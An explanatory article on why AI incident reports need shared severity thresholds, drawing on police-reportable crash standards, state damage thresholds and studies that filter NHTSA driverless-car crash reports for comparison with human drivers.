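# Shared severity thresholds for AI incident reports and the example of the police-reportable crash

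## Why can AI incident reports from different developers not simply be counted?

An AI incident report is a notice, usually from the company that built or runs an AI system, that the system has caused harm or come close to it. Until recently, most companies could decide whether to send one, but the largest developers are losing that choice. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, that include incident reporting, according to the think-tank report *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026). The European Union's AI Act also requires incident reporting.

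According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), one aim of California's SB 53 is to learn more about AI risks in order to inform later policy. The state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives the incident reports, will begin publishing anonymized yearly summaries by January 1, 2027, the National Law Review notes. Legislators, insurers and journalists will also want to compare companies. But if one developer filed forty reports in a year and another filed five, that would not by itself show that the first developer's AI was eight times as dangerous.

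Nobody could tell from those two numbers. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes up how readily incidents reach the record, how much people use the system, and how often it does harm per use. Reaching the record takes several steps, and pulling those apart gives a formula with five factors:

> expected reports = exposure × harmful events per unit of exposure × share above the threshold × share the developer notices × share of those it reports

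Each share applies to what remains after the earlier factors, so the formula is true by definition. The count is called "expected" because the actual count varies by chance from year to year.

### The five factors

Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. It can outweigh every other influence on the number of incidents. The robotaxi company Waymo drove 74,000 miles in Phoenix without a human driver in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024, according to company figures in *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). At a constant crash rate per mile, its yearly number of crashes would still have grown about 280-fold.

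Most readers want to know the rate of harmful events per unit of exposure, which can move in the opposite direction from the count. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that Americans seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm had about 4 million conversations with chatbots in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimated that the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 ones. The number of harmful conversations therefore rose by about two-thirds, while their share fell from 60% to 33%. A count alone would have shown only the rise. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures to every other company's chatbots, and the team's own simulation put a weight of only 58.6% on the interpretation that use grew while harm per conversation fell.

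Incident counts also depend on what is considered an event. Near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not, are common. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm and under 1% did major harm. A company that files its near misses will therefore look far worse than one that files only harms. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares definitions of an AI incident and finds that they disagree on whether to include near misses. It also lists as unsolved whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. If a chatbot gives the same bad advice to ten thousand people, that could be counted as one incident or as ten thousand.

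A severity scale is an ordered set of grades for how bad an event was. US police, for instance, grade crash injuries from "killed" down to "no apparent injury". A reporting threshold is the least severe event on such a scale that a rule requires a company to report. A small change in the threshold can greatly change the number of reports, because mild events usually far outnumber severe ones. In the automated-vehicle records that *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) analyzes, 96% of incidents are rated negligible or minor.

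This is the factor that a common threshold addresses, by setting the same severity cutoff for every developer. The share of events above the cutoff can still differ because one company's failures may be more severe than another's, and a comparison should show that real difference.

Before a developer can report an incident, someone must also detect the harm and recognize that an AI system played a part in it, and the developer is often badly placed to do either. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative-AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. Those were production faults inside a professional service. Developers have much less information about harm that occurs in a private conversation or inside the product of a deployer (an organization that uses someone else's model).

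Finally, the developer has to report what it noticed. It may judge that an event doesn't qualify, fear the consequences, or not comply. Wei and Heim write that when some US states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, companies did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which preceded SB 53, warns of low compliance even with mandatory reporting and gives adverse reactions to vaccines as an example.

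Underreporting means that some events above a threshold never reach the authorities, either because nobody noticed them or because nobody passed them on. Teoh and colleagues cite an estimate that drivers left over half of US crashes in 2019 unreported to the police, and about a third of the crashes that injured someone. In France, a study of 59,714 road casualties put the police reporting rate at 37.7%, according to *Counting the Uncounted* (2026). AI incidents are probably reported no more reliably than crashes, which are familiar, cause visible damage and have a well-known number to call.

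The American figures also show that the factors affect one another. People report injury crashes more reliably than crashes in general, so raising a threshold tends to raise the share of qualifying events that are recorded. A common threshold can therefore reduce underreporting a little, but it cannot eliminate it, and it does not account for exposure.

### Two developers with the same 1,000 events

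Two hypothetical developers, A and B, each run a system that holds 10 million conversations a year and does some harm in one of every 10,000. Each therefore has 1,000 harmful events a year: 800 minor (80%), 180 moderate (18%) and 20 serious (2%). We assume for now that both developers notice every event and report all those their own rule covers. A's rule covers all harmful events, while B's covers only moderate and serious ones.

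If developer A files 1,000 incident reports and developer B files 200 only because A has a lower severity threshold for reporting, A looks five times as dangerous as B. The table shows some variations of this example.

| Case | Reports from A | Reports from B |
|---|---|---|
| A reports everything, B reports moderate and worse | 1,000 | 200 |
| Both report moderate and worse | 200 | 200 |
| Both report serious events only | 20 | 20 |
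| Both report moderate and worse, but A notices 90% of these and B notices 50% | 180 | 100 |
| As in the top row, but B has 3,000 harmful events | 1,000 | 600 |

A shared threshold at either level removes the false gap, but it doesn't correct for differences in monitoring. In the fourth row, A looks almost twice as bad as B because it monitors its own system more closely. A regulator who ranked companies on such numbers would be punishing good monitoring. The last row is the most worrying for the use of raw counts, because B does three times as much harm as A and still looks safer.

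The numbers are invented, but thresholds have this effect on real reports too. Since 2021, the US road-safety regulator's Standing General Order has required named companies to report crashes involving driving automation. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, applied five alternative thresholds to 2,450 of these crashes. Depending on the threshold, between 319 (13.0%) and 1,052 (42.9%) of them qualified. The thresholds that gave the lowest and highest counts both include any crash that set off an airbag or caused at least a minor visible injury. The one that gave the highest count also includes any crash after which a vehicle was towed, and that criterion alone more than triples the count.

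Outsiders often cannot even see where each AI developer sets its internal threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) records OpenAI's statement that its response plans include escalation thresholds. For Google DeepMind, the institute found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents. The Cal OES web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, which directs developers to the filing portal, gives inconsistent or insufficient reporting by some developers as a reason for making reporting compulsory.

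### Early warning, investigation and comparison

How high a threshold should be depends on what the reports are for. Governments may want early warning of new dangers, material for investigating a particular event, or a fair comparison between companies. A threshold that works well for one of these purposes can be nearly useless for another.

A low threshold is better for early warning. A single report of an unfamiliar failure is useful even if the failure hurt nobody, and it hardly matters whether the count is complete. Near misses are especially useful, partly because they are so common. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. The aviation and nuclear power industries collect reports of them, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system that does so for AI.

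A high reporting threshold can exclude incidents that matter for early warning. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that a prominent hacking incident involving OpenAI fell outside SB 53. A low threshold can bring in more reports than staff can read. *The California Report* recommends starting with a tightly defined set of harms and widening it after periodic review, because overly inclusive criteria in other fields "risk drowning signal in noise". That is a reasonable worry for an office with few staff, but the surprises that early warning is meant to catch are the most likely to fall outside the first version of the rule.

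Reporting for investigation calls for a higher severity threshold, because reconstructing one event in detail takes logs, access to the system and a lot of expert time. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes a draft of the EU's code of practice that would require companies to supply the chain of events behind a serious incident and an analysis of its root cause. Few companies could write such reports for hundreds of minor events a year, and few regulators could review them. So mandatory reporting in other industries generally starts at grave harm, such as a death or serious injury. Wei and Heim suggest that for the gravest AI incidents, a company might send a short notice soon after discovery and add the findings later.

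Investigation can also hinder early warning, because people who expect a report to lead to a fine have a reason to withhold anything they aren't required to disclose. Wei and Heim observe that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, and they suggest that governments may need separate systems for the two.

Comparison is more demanding than either. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, treat watching for incidents and comparing systems as different kinds of measurement, and argue that people go wrong when they take data from the one and use it for the other. To compare companies, everyone has to apply the same cut, and it has to sit high enough that companies notice and report most of what lies above it. But it must also sit low enough to leave something to count. If A and B each expect 20 serious events a year, then 15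 for one and 25 for the other could easily be luck. With 200 expected events each, a split of 150 and 250 would be very hard to explain that way. (This assumes that the events are independent of one another. One bad software update can cause hundreds of failures at once, and then even large counts become jumpy.)

Some thresholds in current law are far too high for comparing developers. One branch of California's definition applies only once an event has killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, or destroyed more than $1 billion of property, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026). In most years nearly every company should have a count of zero, so the counts could not be used to rank companies.

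Comparing developers' incident counts also requires knowing how much people use each system, which the reports may not show. The California statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires an incident report to include four things: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. It does not list a severity grade or a measure of how much people use the system. Outsiders may also be unable to match incidents to companies, because the public summaries are anonymized.

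Comparison therefore requires a threshold somewhere in the middle, and road safety has long had one. A police-reportable crash is one serious enough that the law requires reporting it to the police or, in some studies, that a reasonable person would report it. This standard excludes light scrapes but includes many nonfatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues applied the reasonable-person version to the reports that driverless-car companies file under the Standing General Order, and judged that only 22% of the crashes met it or might have met it.

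## What is a police-reportable crash, and how does the standard vary?

In most US states, a crash is reportable if it injures or kills someone, or if it does more than a set amount of property damage. A crash that breaks a cyclist's wrist meets the standard even if the car is undamaged, and so does one that destroys an empty parked van. A crash in which two cars brush bumpers in slow traffic usually doesn't meet it.

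Some places test for damage differently. Pennsylvania requires a report if the crash disabled a vehicle, and Ohio has no minimum, according to *Crash Data Availability and Best Practices Across the U.S.* (Younes and Noland, 2025). In Ontario, Canada, any damage to highway property also counts, according to *Collision Reporting*, the London Police Service's web page for drivers. Location can matter as well as severity. The Phoenix Police Department's *Traffic Accident Investigation* (2021), an order to its officers, puts collisions on private property in a separate category, so even a severe crash in a parking lot may not count as a traffic crash.

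### The driver's duty and the officer's duty

"Police-reportable" can refer to a driver's duty to tell the authorities about a crash or to an officer's duty to write a report on it. These duties often have different thresholds, even within one state.

In Arizona, drivers must notify the police immediately only if someone is injured or killed, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' *SB 1223*, a summary of a 2019 bill. But under the Arizona Legislature's *28-667. Written accident report; definition*, an officer who investigates a crash must write a full report if it caused injury or death, if it did more than $2,000 of damage to any person's property, or if the officer issued a citation. For other crashes, the officer fills in only part of the form, giving the time and place, the people involved, a short narrative and a simple diagram.

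If two drivers in Phoenix do $15,000 of damage to each other's cars and nobody is hurt, the law does not require them to call the police, and they can leave the matter to their insurers. But if one of them calls and an officer comes to investigate, the officer must write a full report. Whether the crash enters the state's records therefore depends on whether one of them chooses to call.

The same dollar threshold can trigger different duties, so a table that lists both California and Texas at "$1,000" is correct but rather misleading. In California, drivers must notify the Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days of a crash that causes more than $1,000 in damage, according to CalMatters' *AB 1499* (2025). In Texas, the police must file a crash report when damage reaches $1,000, according to Texas Policy Research's *HB 4649*.

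Police practice also varies, especially for property-damage-only crashes, in which nobody is recorded as injured. Some jurisdictions have stopped collecting data on these crashes to save time or money, and others no longer send sworn officers to them, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, in *Agency Request for Information; State Property Damage Only (PDO) Data Collection Practices* (2024).

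Police save time on damage-only crashes mostly by not attending them. *Crash Data State Law Change Impacts* (Morris, 2025), a University of Minnesota presentation, describes a timing study of such crashes with one police department. Officers needed as little as 14 minutes for the report, but the whole response took up to 85 minutes, including the drive, clearing the road and waiting for other responders. A shorter form would therefore save little. To save most of that time, a department has to leave the drivers to handle the crash themselves, and then there may be no report.

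### How high the damage threshold is

Younes and Noland write that most states set their damage thresholds between $250 and $3,000. North Dakota has a higher threshold and requires drivers to notify the police when a crash causes at least $4,000 in total damage, according to the State of North Dakota.

Published figures for these thresholds are not always reliable. Teoh and colleagues, who compared Waymo's cars with human drivers from 2021 to 2024, give Arizona's threshold as $300, against $1,000 in California and Texas. They cite no source for the $300 figure, which is almost certainly wrong. A federal catalogue of state crash forms, *Crash Forms* (2014), already listed Arizona's threshold as $1,000. The 2019 bill raised it to $2,000, and the Phoenix police order, revised in August 2021, uses that amount.

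The mistake does not affect the crash rates that Teoh and colleagues calculated, because they sorted the driverless-car reports by asking what a reasonable person would have reported, without applying a dollar amount. It does affect how a reader interprets the human side of the comparison. Someone who believed the $300 would expect Arizona's police records to include far more minor crashes than those of Texas. In fact Arizona requires a full report only at twice the Texas figure. (Arizona's partial reports complicate this a little, since police agencies must pass reports to the state's transportation department, and some smaller crashes may reach its records that way.)

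States also differ in how they add up the damage. Arizona counts the damage to any one person's property, whereas Virginia counts the total. If a collision does $1,600 of damage to each of two people's cars, neither loss exceeds Arizona's $2,000 threshold for a full report, so the officer there writes only a partial one. The total damage is $3,200, so the same crash exceeds Virginia's threshold of $3,000, even though that threshold is higher than Arizona's.

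Someone also has to estimate the damage at the roadside. The laws in Virginia, North Dakota and Ontario refer to "apparent" damage, so nobody has to wait for a repair bill, but the people deciding may not know what repairs cost. In CTV News' *New threshold for reporting collisions in Ontario*, a police sergeant in Waterloo, Ontario, acknowledged that drivers are often unsure whether the damage is enough to require a report.

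### What inflation does to a fixed amount

When repairs become more expensive, a fixed dollar threshold covers more and more minor crashes. If repair costs grow at a yearly rate *g*, then after *n* years a threshold of *T* dollars is worth only this much in the repair prices of the year when legislators set it:

> T ÷ (1 + g)ⁿ

If costs grow 4% a year, a $1,000 threshold is worth only $456 after twenty years, in the dollars of the year it was set. The unamended law then covers dents that legislators meant to exclude.

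Ontario kept its threshold at C$2,000 from 2015 until the end of 2024. In CTV News' *Ontario drivers could see changes to vehicle collision reporting*, a Toronto constable said that C$2,000 in damage "could be a scratch", so by then almost every collision had to be reported to the police. An insurance executive in the same article partly blamed the technology in newer cars. The province raised the threshold to C$5,000 on January 1, 2025, and the Waterloo sergeant said that most of the collisions his officers attended already exceeded that amount.

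North Dakota waited longer to raise its reporting threshold. At a hearing of the North Dakota Senate Transportation Committee (1999), a representative of the state's insurance agents cited inflation and asked for an increase from $1,000 to $2,000. The threshold was still $1,000 twenty years later, when the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1065* (2019) raised it to $4,000. That amount matches the 1999 standard only if repair costs grew by about 7% a year over those two decades. If they grew more slowly, the state now leaves out crashes that would have counted in 1999.

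The insurance agents complained that a reported accident went on the driver's record and made it harder to sell that driver a policy, a concern unrelated to crash statistics. When Alberta moved to a C$5,000 threshold, it wanted fewer reports of minor collisions but also wanted to keep it difficult to resell damaged vehicles fraudulently, according to Daily Hive's *How you report property damage from a collision is changing in Alberta* (2023). A threshold that researchers use to measure severity also reflects any other purposes legislators had for it.

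Virginia and Wyoming also changed their rules in 2025. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 255* (2025) doubled the dollar amount at which an officer must write a report. Wyoming replaced its dollar threshold with a requirement that drivers call the police if a crash leaves a vehicle too damaged to drive, according to the bill-tracking service PRIA. The table lists these changes and Minnesota's, which also abolished a dollar threshold.

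| Place | Year of change | Old damage trigger | New damage trigger | Whose duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 2019 | $1,000 | Over $2,000 to any one person's property | Officer |
| North Dakota | 2019 | $1,000 | $4,000 | Driver |
| Alberta | 2024 | C$2,000 | C$5,000 | Driver |
| Minnesota | 2024 | $1,000 | Vehicle needs a tow, or damage to roadside property | Officer |
| Ontario | 2025 | C$2,000 | C$5,000 in total, or damage to highway property | Driver |
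| Virginia | 2025 | $1,500 | $3,000 in total | Officer |
| Wyoming | 2025 | $1,000 | Vehicle too damaged to drive | Driver |

Insurance claims give a rough idea of how many crashes such changes remove. According to the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Collision coverage* (2025), about 20% of US collision claims in 2024 came to less than $2,000, about 30% to less than $3,000 and roughly half to less than $5,000. The comparison is loose because each claim covers one vehicle, while many thresholds apply to the total damage to all vehicles in a crash. The figures also leave out the policyholder's deductible, typically $251 to $500, and presumably many small repairs that people pay for without making a claim.

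### Minnesota's tow test

A tow test avoids both the drift and the guesswork, because anyone can see whether a vehicle was towed. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *169.09 Collisions*, an officer who investigates a crash must now report it if it kills someone, injures someone who immediately receives medical treatment, disables a vehicle so that it needs a tow, or damages property beside the road.

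The statute defines disabling damage as damage that stops a vehicle from leaving in its usual way, in daylight, even after simple repairs. The definition includes a car that could be driven away but that driving would damage further, and excludes a car whose only damage is a flat tire or a broken headlamp.

Minnesota's injury trigger applies only when someone receives immediate treatment. If a passenger feels fine at the scene but wakes up the next morning with a stiff neck, the officer does not have to report the crash unless it met one of the other criteria.

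Morris warned in February 2025 that the change could eliminate half of the state's damage-only reports, along with some reports of minor or possible injuries. *A canary in the coal mine* (Hill, 2026), an article from the state's transportation department, describes a "dramatic decrease" in damage-only reporting by June 2026. It is unclear how much of this decrease the law caused. Morris notes that the decline began before the change and suggests other contributors, including the pandemic, staffing and a rise in other crime. Hill also attributes part of the decline to understaffed police forces.

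Minnesota also used to require drivers to submit their own crash reports, which provided a second record even when no officer came to the scene. The legislature had already repealed that requirement in 2021 because, Morris explains, it was time-consuming and redundant, though it would look less redundant now.

Hill objects to the missing reports because engineers use minor crashes to find dangerous intersections before somebody dies at one. A few minor crashes at the same intersection might lead to a cheap improvement. This early warning is an argument for a low threshold, but Minnesota has raised its threshold. So far, the state has responded to the missing reports with a three-minute video and a fact sheet meant to persuade police officers to keep reporting crashes that the law no longer requires them to report.

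### What the states have in common

NHTSA acknowledges in its 2024 request that the United States has no uniform crash-reporting standard. The country has something close to a shared severity scale, called KABCO after its five grades. K means killed, A means suspected serious injury, B means suspected minor injury, C means possible injury, and O means no apparent injury (a property-damage-only crash). Not every state uses the scale, but federal rules require every state to define deaths and serious injuries the same way.

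The Model Minimum Uniform Crash Criteria, a set of standard definitions for crash data, supply the required definition of a serious injury, but states may adopt or ignore their definitions of the three milder grades. Some states are still moving toward the criteria. In July 2026, Kansas announced a new statewide reporting system built on them, according to the Salina Post's *KDOT, KHP announce new statewide standard for crash reporting* (2026).

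So the states agree about the worst crashes and agree less as severity falls. A reporting threshold sits near the bottom of the scale, where no binding definitions apply. Even if two states defined all five grades identically, they could still disagree about which damage-only crashes should be reported.

NHTSA's database of fatal crashes applies the same criteria in every state, but more than 99% of crashes are nonfatal, and no complete national dataset covers those. NHTSA estimates national trends from a sample of areas, so its estimates can't be used to assess a particular street. One road-safety advocate told Younes and Noland that a mid-sized city has about five fatal bicycle crashes a year, too few to show which streets need changing. The advocate added that a few feet often make the difference between an injury and a death.

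NHTSA has used police reports for decades but has described the effect of differences between states on data quality as "unclear", and it has been trying to find out how much those differences matter. By October 2024 its researchers had compiled fifteen years of state thresholds for damage-only crashes. The agency then asked states, police forces and others with relevant experience how they handle such crashes, who writes the reports, and how changing a threshold affects costs and data. Comments closed on December 16, 2024. According to the trucking magazine Land Line, NHTSA had said it would review the comments but not respond to them. It does not appear to have published any findings since.

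### How many crashes never reach the police

A police-reported crash is one for which a police report exists, and a police-reportable crash may not become one. To estimate how many go unreported, researchers have to find crashes that are missing from police files. NHTSA has done this twice, using telephone surveys.

The first survey, in 1981, estimated that 47% of crashes were not reported to the police. The second, completed in 2010, put the figure at about 30%, according to NHTSA's *National Telephone Survey of Reported and Unreported Motor Vehicle Crashes* (2015). The 2010 survey reached people on both landlines and cell phones and collected details of 2,299 crashes, 697 of them unreported. The 1981 survey covered only 479 crashes, 264 unreported and 215 reported. Those counts would make 55% unreported, so the published 47% presumably reflects weighting.

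Most of the crashes in both surveys caused only property damage, but in 1981, 13.5% of the respondents who had been in an unreported crash had suffered some bodily injury. People injured in such crashes often treat themselves or go to a family doctor who has no reason to tell the police.

The federal estimate for 2019 that Teoh and colleagues cite, published in 2023, is higher than either survey's. The three figures (47%, 30% and "over half") can't show that Americans became more likely to report crashes and then less likely, because they come from separate exercises decades apart. NHTSA itself cautioned that the 2010 survey captured only one aspect of the problem.

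These percentages also include both drivers who failed to report a crash when the law required it and drivers who had no duty to call the police. Some in the second group had minor crashes below the threshold, and others lived in a state like Arizona, where drivers don't have to call the police about a damage-only crash. Only the first group counts as underreporting in the strict sense.

Injury crashes are a better test, because an injury generally makes a crash reportable however little damage it did. A third of injury crashes went unreported to the police in 2019. A few of these may have involved pain that began only after people had left the scene. Changing the dollar threshold would have made no difference for the rest, because the law already required them to be reported.

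## How were driverless-car reports brought to the police-reportable standard?

NHTSA issued the Standing General Order in June 2021 to learn quickly about possible safety defects, and for the next four years companies running driverless cars had to report even a scratched bumper. NHTSA did not design these reports to match police records, so researchers who wanted to compare the crashes with human drivers' crashes had to work out which ones an ordinary driver would have reported to the police.

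### Who has to report, and when

The order binds only the companies it names, which numbered 106 in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about renewing the order. They include carmakers, robotaxi operators and suppliers of parts and software. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human watches the road. Waymo's robotaxis use an automated driving system, while most assistance features on sale to the public are Level 2.

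A crash falls under the order only if the automation was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until the crash ended. Suppose a car drifts toward a cyclist and the driver grabs the wheel two seconds before impact. A human was steering when the car hit the cyclist, but the automation had clearly contributed. NHTSA justifies the 30 seconds as time for the handover and for confusion about who or what is driving. The rule also covers some crashes in which the human had been driving for a while and the automation played no part.

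The duty to report begins when a company has "notice" of a crash. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) defines notice as information from any source and in any form, including vehicle data, a customer's complaint, a lawsuit or a news story. The company must report the crash without waiting to check whether the information is true.

A company doesn't have to look for crashes. NHTSA warns on its data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, that a manufacturer whose cars send back detailed data may report more crashes than one that relies on hearing from owners. This mostly affects Level 2 cars, which usually belong to private individuals. Robotaxi operators own or manage their fleets, and their cars have cameras and sensors that record nearly everything, so the operators should miss far fewer crashes.

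### From any damage to $1,000

The original order defined a crash as any physical impact that caused, or allegedly caused, any injury or property damage. Companies had to report the most serious crashes within one day and send an update on the tenth day. They had to report every other crash of an automated driving system monthly, with no minimum amount of damage. This monthly requirement didn't cover Level 2 systems, so a company had to report a scratch on a robotaxi but not the same scratch on a car with lane-centering.

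NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on June 16, 2025 and raised the threshold for minor crashes.

| | Original order | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the gravest crashes | One day, plus an update on day ten | Five days |
| What makes a crash that grave | A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a tow, or the involvement of a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a vehicle striking a vulnerable road user, or (automated driving systems only) a tow |
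| Other crashes of automated driving systems | Monthly report, whatever the damage | Monthly report if the company expects more than $1,000 of damage, with two exceptions |
| Other crashes of Level 2 systems | No report | No report |

The exceptions cover crashes with $1,000 of damage or less. A company still has to report one of these if its vehicle was the only one involved or struck another vehicle or an object. For example, a robotaxi that backs into a bollard and does $200 of damage goes into the monthly report, but no one has to report a delivery van that does $200 of damage to a parked robotaxi to NHTSA.

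Unlike police thresholds, NHTSA's depends on which vehicle hit the other, because the agency wanted to filter out crashes in which another vehicle struck a stationary automated one. The agency accepts that the automation can contribute to such crashes, but after reading thousands of reports it concluded that minor ones seldom gave it anything to act on. This is a reasonable way to look for defects, but it means the order's threshold is based partly on severity and partly on a guess about what investigators can learn from a crash.

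The $1,000 matches the damage amount in California and Texas, but the new threshold is higher for injuries. Most states treat any injury crash as reportable to the police. If another car bumps a robotaxi, does $500 of damage and leaves the passenger with a sore neck that never needs a hospital, the company has nothing to report to NHTSA. The damage threshold is also easier for a driverless car to reach. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, points out in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that these cars carry expensive sensors that a minor impact can damage. A bump that costs $400 on an ordinary car could easily pass $1,000 on a robotaxi.

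Companies also have stronger reasons to comply than drivers do. The order allows civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, while a driver who doesn't report a dented door usually risks very little.

### Why NHTSA won't ask for mileage

Several commenters asked NHTSA to expand the order when it came up for renewal in 2026, but the agency refused. NHTSA described the order as an early-warning mechanism and wrote that it was not currently designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons of different technologies. It declined to require companies to report total mileage, saying this would change the program's focus and add to their burden, and noted that it could ask for mileage in a follow-up investigation.

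The order is meant to give early warning, which doesn't depend on mileage, so NHTSA's refusal to collect mileage data fits that purpose. NHTSA also declined to collect reports of near misses, again citing the burden on companies, but that decision is harder to reconcile with early warning. The agency plans to make the order a permanent regulation and says the public may then get another chance to comment on the order's scope.

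### From 1,692 records to 159 crashes

The order gives researchers many reports, most of them about trivial crashes. Teoh and colleagues at IIHS set out to narrow these to crashes comparable with those in police files. They used reports of crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 involving vehicles that can drive without a human in defined conditions, though some had a supervisor on board.

The analysis started with 1,692 records. Many described the same crash, because companies filed updates and because the order sometimes required two companies to report the same event. For example, General Motors owned the robotaxi company Cruise, and both filed a report on every Cruise crash. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents.

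The researchers then dropped 239 incidents. In 107, a human had been driving for longer than a last-moment swerve takes, 88 happened away from public roads, and 76 were not really crashes (some fell into more than one group). One robotaxi had scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot, and a parking gate's arm had come down on another. The researchers also dropped two incidents whose narratives were too incomplete to judge, which left 736 crashes.

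For each crash, the three authors read the company's narrative and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no famous company name on it. They accepted an answer if two of them agreed on it, and discussed the remaining cases until they settled them.

In 2017, two of the same researchers asked whether each crash met the legal threshold for a police report. But people fail to report many crashes that meet it, so that method compares nearly all the qualifying driverless crashes with only some of the human ones. Asking instead what a reasonable person would have done allows for both the threshold and the underreporting, but it makes the answer more subjective, which Teoh and colleagues name as perhaps the study's main limitation.

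The researchers could have avoided this subjectivity by using repair costs or tows, but they rejected both because the sensors on these cars sit in exposed places, where a light tap can break them. Such a tap can lead to a large repair bill and leave the car unable to drive itself, even if it would only have scuffed an ordinary car. The researchers instead looked at the kind of impact, the damage, the likely reason for any tow and the type of injury. They judged that a crash was unlikely to reach the police if someone complained of pain but then left the scene. They counted every crash in which an airbag went off, because that indicates a harder impact and airbags are costly to replace.

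They answered "yes" for 80 crashes, "maybe" for 79 and "no" for 577. Their headline figure of 22% counts both "yes" and "maybe", so about half the crashes in it are doubtful cases. Including these is cautious when comparing driverless cars with human drivers, because it can only make the driverless cars look worse. When comparing two driverless-car companies, including or excluding them could favor either company, so neither choice is cautious.

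As a check, the authors looked at whether each report mentioned police involvement. It did for 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" ones and 16% of the "no" ones, so their judgments are clearly related to police involvement. Their figures don't support very well their suggestion that the true number of crashes reported to police may be lower than their estimate. Applied to the number of crashes in each group, the percentages give about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 they counted as reportable. About half of the 180 are crashes they had marked "no". Police may turn up to a minor bump because it involves a robotaxi, a possibility the authors deliberately set aside in their question.

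### What the common standard did to the company figures

The table shows the results for each company.

| Company | Crashes in sample | Yes | Maybe | Share yes or maybe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 488 | 39 | 50 | 18% |
| Cruise | 141 | 33 | 17 | 35% |
| Zoox | 53 | 5 | 5 | 19% |
| Others | 54 | 3 | 7 | 19% |

Before the researchers applied their standard, Waymo had about 3.5 times as many crashes as Cruise (488 to 141). Afterwards it had about 1.8 times as many (89 to 50). If only the "yes" crashes count, the ratio is 1.2 (39 to 33).

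The common standard therefore removed much of the apparent gap between the companies, but the remaining gap doesn't show which company was safer. Waymo had more reportable crashes in total, but it kept expanding after Cruise took its driverless cars off the road in October 2023. In 2023, the last year in which both companies ran cars with no human driver on board, Cruise's driverless cars had 38 reportable crashes and Waymo's had 16. Judging safety from either the totals or the 2023 figures requires knowing how far each fleet drove.

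Cruise's 35% is also ambiguous. Its crashes may have been more severe, but a company that failed to report half of its minor scrapes would also show a high share of serious crashes. These percentages can't show which explanation is right.

Only Waymo publishes its mileage, so Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. Its cars had 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million miles without a human driver, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Both rates exclude freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60% to 75%.

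That result depends on filtering the reports. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 of the 736 crashes in the sample. Dividing all 372 by the same mileage gives about 7.4 crashes per million miles, which would make Waymo's crash rate look more than 80% higher than that of human drivers.

The result depends heavily on three authors' judgment of which crashes were reportable. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 reportable crashes over that distance. For Waymo to have done no better than human drivers, the authors would have to have wrongly marked about 139 of 308 crashes as "no". That is hard to believe, even allowing for the police-involvement figures. The exact size of Waymo's advantage is much less certain, since it grows from 68% to about 88% if only the "yes" crashes count.

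Reading every narrative also takes a lot of time. The sample included 362 crashes from 2024, but NHTSA expects companies to report about 5,425 crashes of automated driving systems a year under the current order. Teoh and colleagues call their method unsustainable. They want NHTSA to require mileage data, grade injuries on the KABCO scale that police use, and record damage in standard categories such as a dented panel or broken glass.

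### Handing the reading to a language model

Jang used a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, to apply the police-reportable standard to the driverless-car reports. Unlike the IIHS study, Jang's examined whether some types of crash make up a larger share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. That comparison doesn't require mileage, so Jang could include every company that files reports.

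Jang still had to remove the minor crashes first, and did so in two ways. The first set an objective minimum of a minor visible injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. The second had the model answer a written version of the reasonable-person question. The default answer was "no", and the model could answer "yes" only if the narrative contained one of eight listed facts, such as a complaint of pain, a struck pedestrian, or police at the scene. Jang instructed it to ignore sensor damage, the company's name and the mere fact that the automated vehicle needed a tow. Jang accepted a difference between driverless and human crashes only if it held under both definitions.

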